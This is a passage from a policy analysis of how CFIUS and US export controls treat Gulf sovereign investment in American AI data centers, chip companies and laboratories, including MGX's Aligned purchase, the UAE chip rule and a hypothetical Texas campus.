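Of the 61 Emirati notices from 2023 to 2025, 42 concerned companies in finance, information and services, a category that includes data centers. But investors from all countries filed only 12 notices in those years for companies in computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting. Even if all 12 had come from the Emirates, they would have made up about a fifth of Emirati notices, though a data center owner might also be classed as a property company. The Emirati figures therefore mostly cover other businesses and provide little information about AI compute.

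The report also covers investors from countries that take part in a boycott of Israel, a group that included Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait. It lists ten Saudi acquisitions in 2025. Only three had public prices, which totaled $58.53 billion. CFIUS cleared each of the ten or examined it under its procedures for non-notified transactions.

### The risk matrix

The policy promised objective standards for the fast track, and investors had long asked how CFIUS assesses risk in general. In July 2026, CFIUS published a matrix with eight categories. The last column gives examples from AI computing that are not part of the matrix.

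| Category | The US business at risk | Example in AI computing |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Owns, operates or services it | A power plant that feeds both a campus and the grid |
| Cybersecurity | Protects sensitive clients, or has weak defenses itself | A data center operator with poor login controls |
| Information security | Holds sensitive operational or technical data | A cloud company that stores a defense contractor's files |
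| Personal data security | Holds sensitive personal data | A laboratory with health details from chatbot users |
| Product integrity | Supplies products that security missions need | AI chips that an owner could secretly alter |
| Proximity | Is near a US government site | A campus beside an air base |
| Supply assurance | Supplies products or services that security missions need | Computing capacity that an owner could cut off |
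| Technology transfer | Owns or develops sensitive technology | Chip designs or model weights |

CFIUS staff describe the matrix's categories as simplified and incomplete, and the matrix is not binding. CFIUS could still raise two concerns that have no category in it. The first is that an owner might cut research and let a Chinese competitor get ahead, as CFIUS feared Broadcom would, and the annual report still lists lost technological competitiveness among the Committee's concerns. The second is that a state might use its own data center to train models it could not otherwise build.

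The matrix also shows that mitigation will be hard to keep short, since its sample measures include outside monitors, compliance certificates and inspection rights, most of which have no natural end date. Kirkland & Ellis noted that the 2025 annual report is the first to list proxy agreements as a mitigation measure. A sovereign fund interested mainly in long-term rent might accept one for a data center, since it would give up influence but could still collect the income while approved Americans voted its shares.

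### Jupiter Systems and Emcore

The tougher side of the policy produced results sooner than the fast track. On July 8, 2025, Trump ordered Suirui International, a Chinese-owned company in Hong Kong, to sell Jupiter Systems, an American maker of video display systems that it had bought in 2020. Suirui did not comply, and the Justice Department sued to enforce the order. A federal court in Washington rejected the constitutional objections of Suirui's parent company and granted a preliminary injunction to move the sale forward. Kirkland & Ellis reported in August 2026 that the case was still open.

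In January 2026 Trump ordered the Chinese-controlled HieFo to give up the chip assets it had bought from Emcore for a reported $2.9 million in 2024.

Neither small size nor the time since closing protects a deal from review. Huawei's purchase of 3Leaf's assets had already shown that small deals could be reviewed, but CFIUS caught that one within months, whereas Jupiter's owner had run the company for five years. By then a buyer has usually combined staff, products and data, and a forced sale can't recover what it has learned. The government may prefer a late remedy to none, but the delay is a reason to find such deals earlier.

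The two orders matter to Gulf funds because a state fund that takes a sensitive stake in an AI company without filing with CFIUS has no safe harbor. A later administration could examine the stake at a time when relations with the Gulf are different. However, both orders involved Chinese-controlled owners, and nothing in either case suggests that CFIUS is looking for old Gulf investments to unwind.

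The annual figures are easy to misread because CFIUS assigns a presidential decision to the year in which the parties filed, not the year of the order. It reports two decisions for 2025, almost certainly Jupiter and Emcore. Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* identifies them as Jupiter and U.S. Steel, which both received orders that year, but CFIUS dates the U.S. Steel filing to 2024.

### Nippon Steel returns with new terms

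Nippon Steel, a private Japanese company, got the opposite result. President Biden had blocked its purchase of U.S. Steel, but it completed the deal on June 18, 2025, after a second CFIUS review, this one under Trump. Mondaq's *Foreign Investment into the United States* reports that the company promised $11 billion in investment and no layoffs, and signed a security agreement that gives the US government a golden share, which carries power over certain company decisions.

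The buyer and the target were the same in both reviews, so the new terms and the new President account for the reversal. Outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered, because Biden might have refused even the later terms and Trump might have accepted weaker ones. Kirkland & Ellis advises against treating the case as a model, because the companies had also sued and the dispute was unusually public.

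A golden share is also about as open-ended as a condition can be, although Trump had asked for agreements that companies could finish. Spain sought similar lasting influence over Telefónica, but it had to buy its stake. A golden share could suit an AI data center, where the government may not know in advance which decisions will matter. An agreement has to list the owner's duties, while a veto would let the government respond to a new tenant or a planned sale when it comes up. However, the government would also gain an interest in the company's success and might become slower to punish it.

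A new President can allow a blocked deal on different terms, but the safe harbor normally stops him from reopening a deal that CFIUS cleared under his predecessor. A Gulf fund that files while the US government welcomes its money can therefore keep the approval if relations later worsen, as long as it told CFIUS the truth and follows any agreement it signed.

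## Sovereign-funded data centers and chips measured against the record

Probably the largest sovereign-backed purchase of AI infrastructure in the United States closed on July 21, 2026. A group that included Abu Dhabi's MGX bought all of Aligned Data Centers, a Dallas company that builds data centers and leases them to cloud and technology companies, at a valuation of about $40 billion. Aligned Data Centers (2026) reported 51 campuses with more than 6.4 gigawatts of capacity, including planned sites.

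### Buying existing companies

MGX's influence over Aligned is hard to measure because it invested in two ways. It bought directly, alongside the infrastructure arm of the American asset manager BlackRock, and it had co-founded the third buyer, the AI Infrastructure Partnership, with BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia. The National (2025) identifies MGX's chief executive as the partnership's vice chairman. Kirkland & Ellis (2025) lists the Kuwait Investment Authority and Singapore's Temasek among the partnership's anchor investors, so money from three governments went into one American company. The law firm Milbank separately advised Kuwait's infrastructure arm, Wren House, on the closing (Milbank, 2026), which suggests Kuwait had more to negotiate than a passive fund investor normally would.

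The closing announcement does not mention CFIUS, and it gives neither the buyers' individual shares nor their veto rights, so it does not show whether any foreign investor gained control. The buyers very probably filed with CFIUS, because they had made the deal subject to regulatory approvals and closing without a safe harbor would have been very risky. If CFIUS cleared the purchase, it may or may not have imposed conditions.

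The closest precedent for conditions on the Aligned deal is ST Telemedia's purchase of Global Crossing, another American network operator bought by a friendly state's investor. Aligned's terms could be lighter wherever its tenants own and run the machines. The owner would still control the doors, power and cooling, and tampering with cooling can cause damage. In October 2026 attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature, and the stores had to throw away stock. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) cites the attack as a warning to data center developers. Aligned's buyers kept its managers and promised it "operational independence," but only in a press release, which no agency can enforce.

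MGX has also invested in chips. In September 2025 it joined the American private equity firm Silver Lake in buying 51 percent of Altera from Intel, and it announced its part only after the deal had closed, according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX Joins Silver Lake in Deal for Intel’s Altera* (2025). Altera makes the same type of reprogrammable chip as Lattice, and President Trump had blocked Lattice's sale to Canyon Bridge eight years earlier. In both cases state money backed a private equity firm. But Canyon Bridge had a single Chinese state investor, while Silver Lake is an established manager with many clients, and MGX's share of the purchase is not public. Silver Lake does have another tie to Abu Dhabi, since it was also a shareholder in G42. The outcomes most likely differed because of which government supplied the money. The Lattice case suggests that a reviewer should check whether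 the manager really makes the decisions and whether the state investor can see the chip designs.

### New sites and investment funds

MGX was one of the founding investors in Stargate. Because Stargate's data centers are greenfield projects, they may fall only under CFIUS's real estate rules. No earlier American case fits well. The closest parallel is the planned French-Emirati campus, where a French state bank can object as a partner. The US government has no such role in most new projects, so the tenant would have to set the security terms in its lease.

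Gulf companies can also expand in the United States by renting space and installing their own machines. Core42, the cloud business of G42, is tripling its American data center capacity, according to the UAE Embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships*. If it does so without buying a business, neither CFIUS nor the export rules would normally apply. G42 was in that position when it owned Cerebras machines in the United States.

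Other state money goes through funds. In *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*, Nagraj (July 1, 2026) reported that MGX's first fund had drawn interest from investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser, chairs MGX, and its anchor backers were Mubadala and G42. The fund has invested in 14 companies (Quartz, 2026).

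The source of the $49 billion matters little for the duty to file, because only the state's interest in the fund's manager counts. MGX would still be a state investor if a Texas pension fund had supplied a tenth of the money. By the same test, CFIUS should ask Kuwait and Temasek what decisions they can make in the AI Infrastructure Partnership rather than how much they invested.

Kuwait's sovereign fund is also backing Helix Digital Infrastructure, a $10 billion venture with the American investment firm KKR, Nvidia and the power company Vistra. Adam Selipsky, who used to run Amazon's cloud business, leads it. Semafor describes plans for data centers, power plants, transmission networks and fiber links to serve the largest cloud companies. The power plants could matter more to CFIUS than the data centers, because plants on the high-voltage grid count as critical infrastructure. A board seat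 could bring Helix under review even if it didn't give Kuwait control, but the same seat in a company that owned only the data centers would not. If Kuwait is a passive partner in a KKR fund, its investment would not bring either company under review.

The same investors are buying abroad. *MGX looks for data center assets in the Asia Pacific* (Warner, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the AI Infrastructure Partnership and Australia's IFM Investors were in exclusive talks to buy Stack Infrastructure's Asia Pacific sites, worth up to $25 billion. Stack has sites in Australia, Japan and Malaysia. Australia would look closely at any foreign government money in the group.

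### Laboratory shares, loans and leases

MGX has invested in three competing laboratories, OpenAI (at a $300 billion valuation), xAI and Anthropic. It co-led an Anthropic round in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026), and later joined the company's $65 billion round. Co-leading a round often gives an investor a larger role in negotiating the terms, but it does not necessarily bring a board seat or technical access, the rights that can subject a minority stake to CFIUS review.

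The best-documented rights of a Gulf investor in an American AI company are still those of G42, which switched to non-voting shares in Cerebras, according to the company's prospectus. Prosperity7, a sovereign-backed investor, led a funding round for Rain AI and was later forced to exit. The two cases suggest that a sovereign-backed investor in an AI laboratory should hold shares without a board seat or technical access, and that reviewers should separately examine anything it buys from the laboratory or sells to it.

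State lenders face the least scrutiny in national security review. The AI Infrastructure Partnership hopes to turn $30 billion of equity into as much as $100 billion of investment by borrowing, and nothing in the CFIUS rules would stop a sovereign fund from supplying ordinary debt to projects like these. Semafor's *AI dominates Gulf deals in Davos* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Humain, the AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's PIF, arranged $1.2 billion from the Saudi National Infrastructure Fund for up to 250 megawatts of data centers in Saudi Arabia. CFIUS has no role in that deal, so the US government's main way to influence it is through export controls on the chips.

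For a loan to an American site, the closest precedents are the South Korean state banks, whose lending CFIUS thought too small to matter, and Sino IC Leasing, the state lender that the Treasury named in the Aixtron decision. AI loans are too large for the reasoning in the Korean case to apply. A sensible condition would settle in advance who runs the site if the borrower defaults, for example an American receiver, and require a CFIUS filing before the lender takes anything over. In a chip lease, the lender would have a claim on the chips, so the terms should also cover where the lender may send them.

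### What computing adds to the older risks

Earlier reviews mostly dealt with owners who might eavesdrop on calls, cut off supplies or take know-how. AI data centers raise further problems, and the matrix CFIUS published in July 2026 covers some of them better than others.

| Risk | How it could happen | Nearest CFIUS category | Possible condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Someone with access to the machines copies the file | Technology transfer, cybersecurity | Encryption keys that the owner does not hold, and limits on outgoing data |
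| Remote use of chips | The investor, or a customer it brings in, logs in from abroad | None fits well; technology transfer is closest | An approved list of users, with logs open to inspectors |
| Priority claim on capacity | A contract puts the investor's work ahead of other customers' | Supply assurance, if a security agency has to wait | Government work goes first in an emergency |
| Withholding the next payment | The investor refuses to fund the next building or round | None; CFIUS has raised lost technological competitiveness elsewhere | Money paid in advance, or a right to bring in other investors |

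Remote use is awkward for a reviewer because the chips never leave the data center. A foreign laboratory that cannot buy the best American chips can still train a model on them by renting time. In the matrix, technology transfer concerns a US business that owns or develops sensitive technology, and a company that rents out other people's chips does neither in the usual sense. WilmerHale advises developers to check who their tenants and cloud customers are and what they will use the machines for. The operator is responsible for this screening, and an investor who also finds the customers has a reason to want lenient checks.

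The threat to withhold money most resembles CFIUS's concern that Broadcom would cut Qualcomm's research spending. Broadcom would have needed control of Qualcomm to do that, but a minority investor in an AI laboratory needs only the option of skipping the next funding round. MGX could make that threat credibly because it already owns shares in the laboratory's competitors. There is no clear public example of a Gulf fund making such a threat. It would be weaker against a laboratory that many private investors want to finance, or one that can sell shares to the public, than against a half-built data center.

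### A $10 billion campus

Suppose an American developer plans a $10 billion campus in Texas, financed with $6 billion in debt and $4 billion in equity. A wholly state-owned Gulf fund supplies 40 percent of the equity, or $1.6 billion. The fund gets one of five board seats and the right to rent a fifth of the computing capacity, for itself or for users it chooses.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the first 200 megawatts of a campus G42 is building in Abu Dhabi would cost $7.6 billion and have computing power equal to 253,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At the same cost per megawatt and per chip, the Texas campus would have about 260 megawatts and the equivalent of 330,000 chips. The fund's one-fifth share would be a little over 50 megawatts, or the equivalent of about 67,000 chips, which is a substantial AI cluster.

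Whether CFIUS can review the deal depends partly on when the fund joins. If the fund founds the venture and the developer contributes only land and equipment, there is no existing business to buy. If the developer has already hired staff, signed a power contract and found a first tenant, the fund is buying into a US business, and its control rights become the issue.

A 40 percent stake and one board seat do not by themselves amount to control. The rules treat a veto over selling the whole company as an ordinary protection for a minority shareholder. A veto over the annual budget or large leases would probably give the fund control, and an investor putting in $1.6 billion may well ask for one.

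If the fund has no such veto, CFIUS can act only if the campus is a TID US business, and an inland data center usually isn't one. A large battery connected to the high-voltage grid would probably make it one. The board seat would then make the stake a covered investment, and because the fund is taking more than 25 percent, the parties would have to file at least 30 days before completion. Without the battery, CFIUS might have no jurisdiction, even though the computers and their users would be the same.

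The right to reserved capacity plays little part in this analysis, although it is probably the fund's most sensitive right. CFIUS could examine that right once it had jurisdiction over the shares. If the fund gave up the shares and signed only a rental contract for the same fifth of the site, the deal would normally fall outside CFIUS review.

If CFIUS did review the campus, it could borrow several conditions from earlier cases. It could require cleared American managers to run security and screen the staff, as at Global Crossing. It could also require a national security committee to handle sensitive work and bar the fund's director from that committee, as at Vodafone. In 2025, CFIUS also required some companies to get approval before foreign nationals visited, according to Kirkland & Ellis.

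The capacity right would need new terms. The fund could name its users in advance, and the American operator could check them, log what they run and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. The fund would need permission to sublet. If a defense contractor rents part of the site, the contractor's work would come first in a crisis. Kirkland & Ellis has seen more supply assurance agreements monitored by the Pentagon, so this last condition would be fairly familiar.

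A condition should also cover the payment schedule. If the fund pays its $1.6 billion in four equal parts, it could still owe $800 million when the campus is half built. Banks normally stop lending if the equity does not arrive, so the fund could hold up a $10 billion project by delaying one $400 million payment. The developer can prevent this with a bank guarantee or a clause that lets it bring in another investor and shrink the fund's stake. Developers often ask for such terms anyway, and CFIUS could require them.

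### Chips in exchange for investment

In 2025 Washington tied Gulf investment in American computing to the export of American chips. The United States and the UAE announced their plan when Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, the United States would help launch a one-gigawatt AI data center in Abu Dhabi as part of a planned five-gigawatt cluster. The UAE promised matching investment in American data centers.

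The promise came on top of a larger one that the White House announced in March, an Emirati framework for investing $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Holland and Maccioni pointed out in *UAE commits to $1.4 trillion US investment, White House says* that the White House did not explain how the total would be reached.

According to *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), written for a Georgetown University research center, a preliminary agreement would have let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips a year. A fifth would have gone to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the country.

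The Saudi arrangement was looser than the Emirati one. Saudi Arabia pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States during the same trip, and Nvidia agreed to sell Humain a first batch of 18,000 chips. As of October 2025, Chavez found no comparable public bilateral framework, and no security agreement for the Nvidia deal. The chip sales therefore depended on ordinary export licences, and the investment rested on a general pledge.

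The Commerce Department did not approve chip exports to G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia until November 2025, when it cleared 35,000 Blackwell processors, enough for a 100-megawatt data center in each country. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that Commerce first pressed the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges and attached security and reporting conditions. Humain received some chips in December 2025. The UAE's first batch arrived in May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

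Washington then changed the rules with *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), effective July 10. Emirati government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, can receive advanced AI chips in the Emirates without a licence. The approval for agencies does not extend to state-owned companies. G42 and Core42 lose their approval on April 6, 2027 unless they become American companies or win a new one. MGX is not on the list, but the Commerce Department intends to treat export applications involving it favorably.

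Other Emirati companies can apply to join. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The rule does not name a role in these decisions for the Defense Department, a member of CFIUS.

The rule also affects the CFIUS filing duty that depends on export licences. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) concludes that some Emirati investors will have to file less often. The relief looks narrow for sovereign funds. Mubadala is a state-owned company and MGX is not on the approved list, so funds like these would probably still have to file if they bought a board seat in an AI chip designer. G42 might not have to, at least until April, though this is uncertain. The regulation still requires a licence to export the most powerful chips anywhere in the world, but Commerce has stopped enforcing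 that requirement for many destinations.

G42 has started looking for a way past the deadline. Its executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

Construction is also under way in Abu Dhabi, where G42 is funding and building the Stargate UAE campus. OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies are to supply and run much of the technology. The embassy expected the first 500 megawatts in 2026. Epoch AI estimated 200 megawatts by December 2026 and a full gigawatt only around January 2028. Even that estimate may be optimistic, because it relied on observations from November 2025, before Iranian attacks disrupted shipping and construction in the region.

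The promised matching investment in the United States is hard to check. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, records that the Emirates reaffirmed their commitment to "matching investments", but gives no total. Whether the promise is met also depends on how investment is counted. Aligned's 6.4 gigawatts of operating and planned capacity exceed the five gigawatts planned for Abu Dhabi, so on paper this one purchase could more than meet the promise. But MGX owns only part of Aligned, and buying existing buildings adds no computing capacity, unlike the $5 billion the buyers committed for expansion. The export rule puts Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, which probably includes pledges or ordinary share portfolios.

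### The arguments over Gulf capital

Supporters of Gulf investment can point to the risks of building in the Gulf. In March 2026 drones hit two Amazon data centers in the Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. A Just Security article by critics of the export rule calculates that a six-month delay, 10 percent higher building costs and modest war insurance would probably push returns in the Emirates below those in the United States. Gulf investors therefore have a commercial reason to put data centers in Texas or Ohio, where American courts and inspectors can reach them. Semafor described the Helix deal as a sign that the war had not put them off investing abroad.

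Chavez argues that if Gulf states build on American chips and cloud services, they have less reason to build on Chinese ones, and American companies can write security terms into the projects. He warns that unless those terms are enforced, the results could be "technically American, but strategically unaligned". He also notes that China is improving its own chips, so the American bargaining position weakens the longer negotiations take.

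Critics reply that the United States has already given away much of that position. According to an article in Just Security, the July rule removed the licence conditions that had limited Chinese remote access to chips in the Emirates, and left Washington with less visibility into facilities that might hold valuable model weights. The article notes no new Emirati security commitments in return and predicts that Saudi Arabia and Israel will ask for the same treatment. It also predicts that the Emirates will gain influence over American AI policy, a worry that applies to money in American laboratories as well.

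The Bureau of Industry and Security answers that the Emirates are a defense partner with working export controls, and that the bureau keeps an officer there. The new rule also leaves in place the general restrictions on dangerous uses and users. These restrictions mainly govern who receives a chip, and they are harder to apply to someone who rents time on a chip that stays in Abu Dhabi. According to the Emirati embassy, a G42 monitoring system lets American partners continuously track the chips' location. That helps against smuggling, but a chip's location does not by itself reveal what a remote customer is running on it.

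The critics' best evidence concerns chips in Abu Dhabi, so it is a weak reason to refuse Gulf money for a campus in Texas. The exchange still links the two. CFIUS would assess risks at the Texas campus, but much of what the United States would give up for the investment, in chips and oversight, would be given up abroad under a different process.

The exchange also puts the Commerce Department in an uncomfortable position, since it pressed the Emirates to invest and sits on CFIUS, the committee that reviews those investments for security. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick met Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala, to review a year of investment, according to the UAE Embassy's *One Year After State Visit, Record Trade and Investment Flows Marked* (2026). On the same visit Al Mubarak saw Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department chairs CFIUS, according to Semafor's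 *Abu Dhabi’s money man pledges accelerated US investment*. Such meetings are normal diplomacy, but they make it harder for CFIUS to refuse a large Emirati deal without damaging the wider bargain.

Another side effect is that the fund in the Texas example could use the chips there without an export licence. Its reserved capacity would be about half of the 100 megawatts for which Commerce approved chips in Abu Dhabi in 2025, and those chips came with security and reporting conditions.

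### Emirati business with the President's family

Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs both MGX and G42, bought a stake of about half a billion dollars in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and Steve Witkoff, his Middle East envoy. Press reports date the agreement to the days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. That May, World Liberty announced that MGX would use World Liberty's dollar-pegged stablecoin to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

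Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee list these deals alongside government decisions that helped the Emirates. They note that the Treasury announced the Known Investor pilot, which the Emirates had reportedly long sought, less than a week after the Binance deal. They also list the end of the CFIUS case over G42 and Cerebras. The first large chip approvals likewise followed the World Liberty purchase, according to an article in Just Security.

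The White House denies any conflict of interest and has said that Trump's assets are in a trust that his children manage. The trust addresses who runs the business, but his family still has a financial interest in it, which is what the critics object to.

The timing alone does not prove that the money changed any decision. Trump had promised a fast track in February 2025, more than two months before the Binance deal, though after the reported date of the World Liberty purchase. The Cerebras case also moved slowly at first under his administration, and the Emirates waited until November for their first big chip approval. But critics can point to the July 2026 rule, which gave the Emirates most of what they wanted with little visible in return. Outsiders cannot check what part CFIUS played because its reviews are secret.

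The dispute may still affect how long the current welcome lasts. A later administration could quickly withdraw the export rule, since the Commerce Department issued it without public comment and could replace it the same way. Reopening a CFIUS clearance would be much harder.
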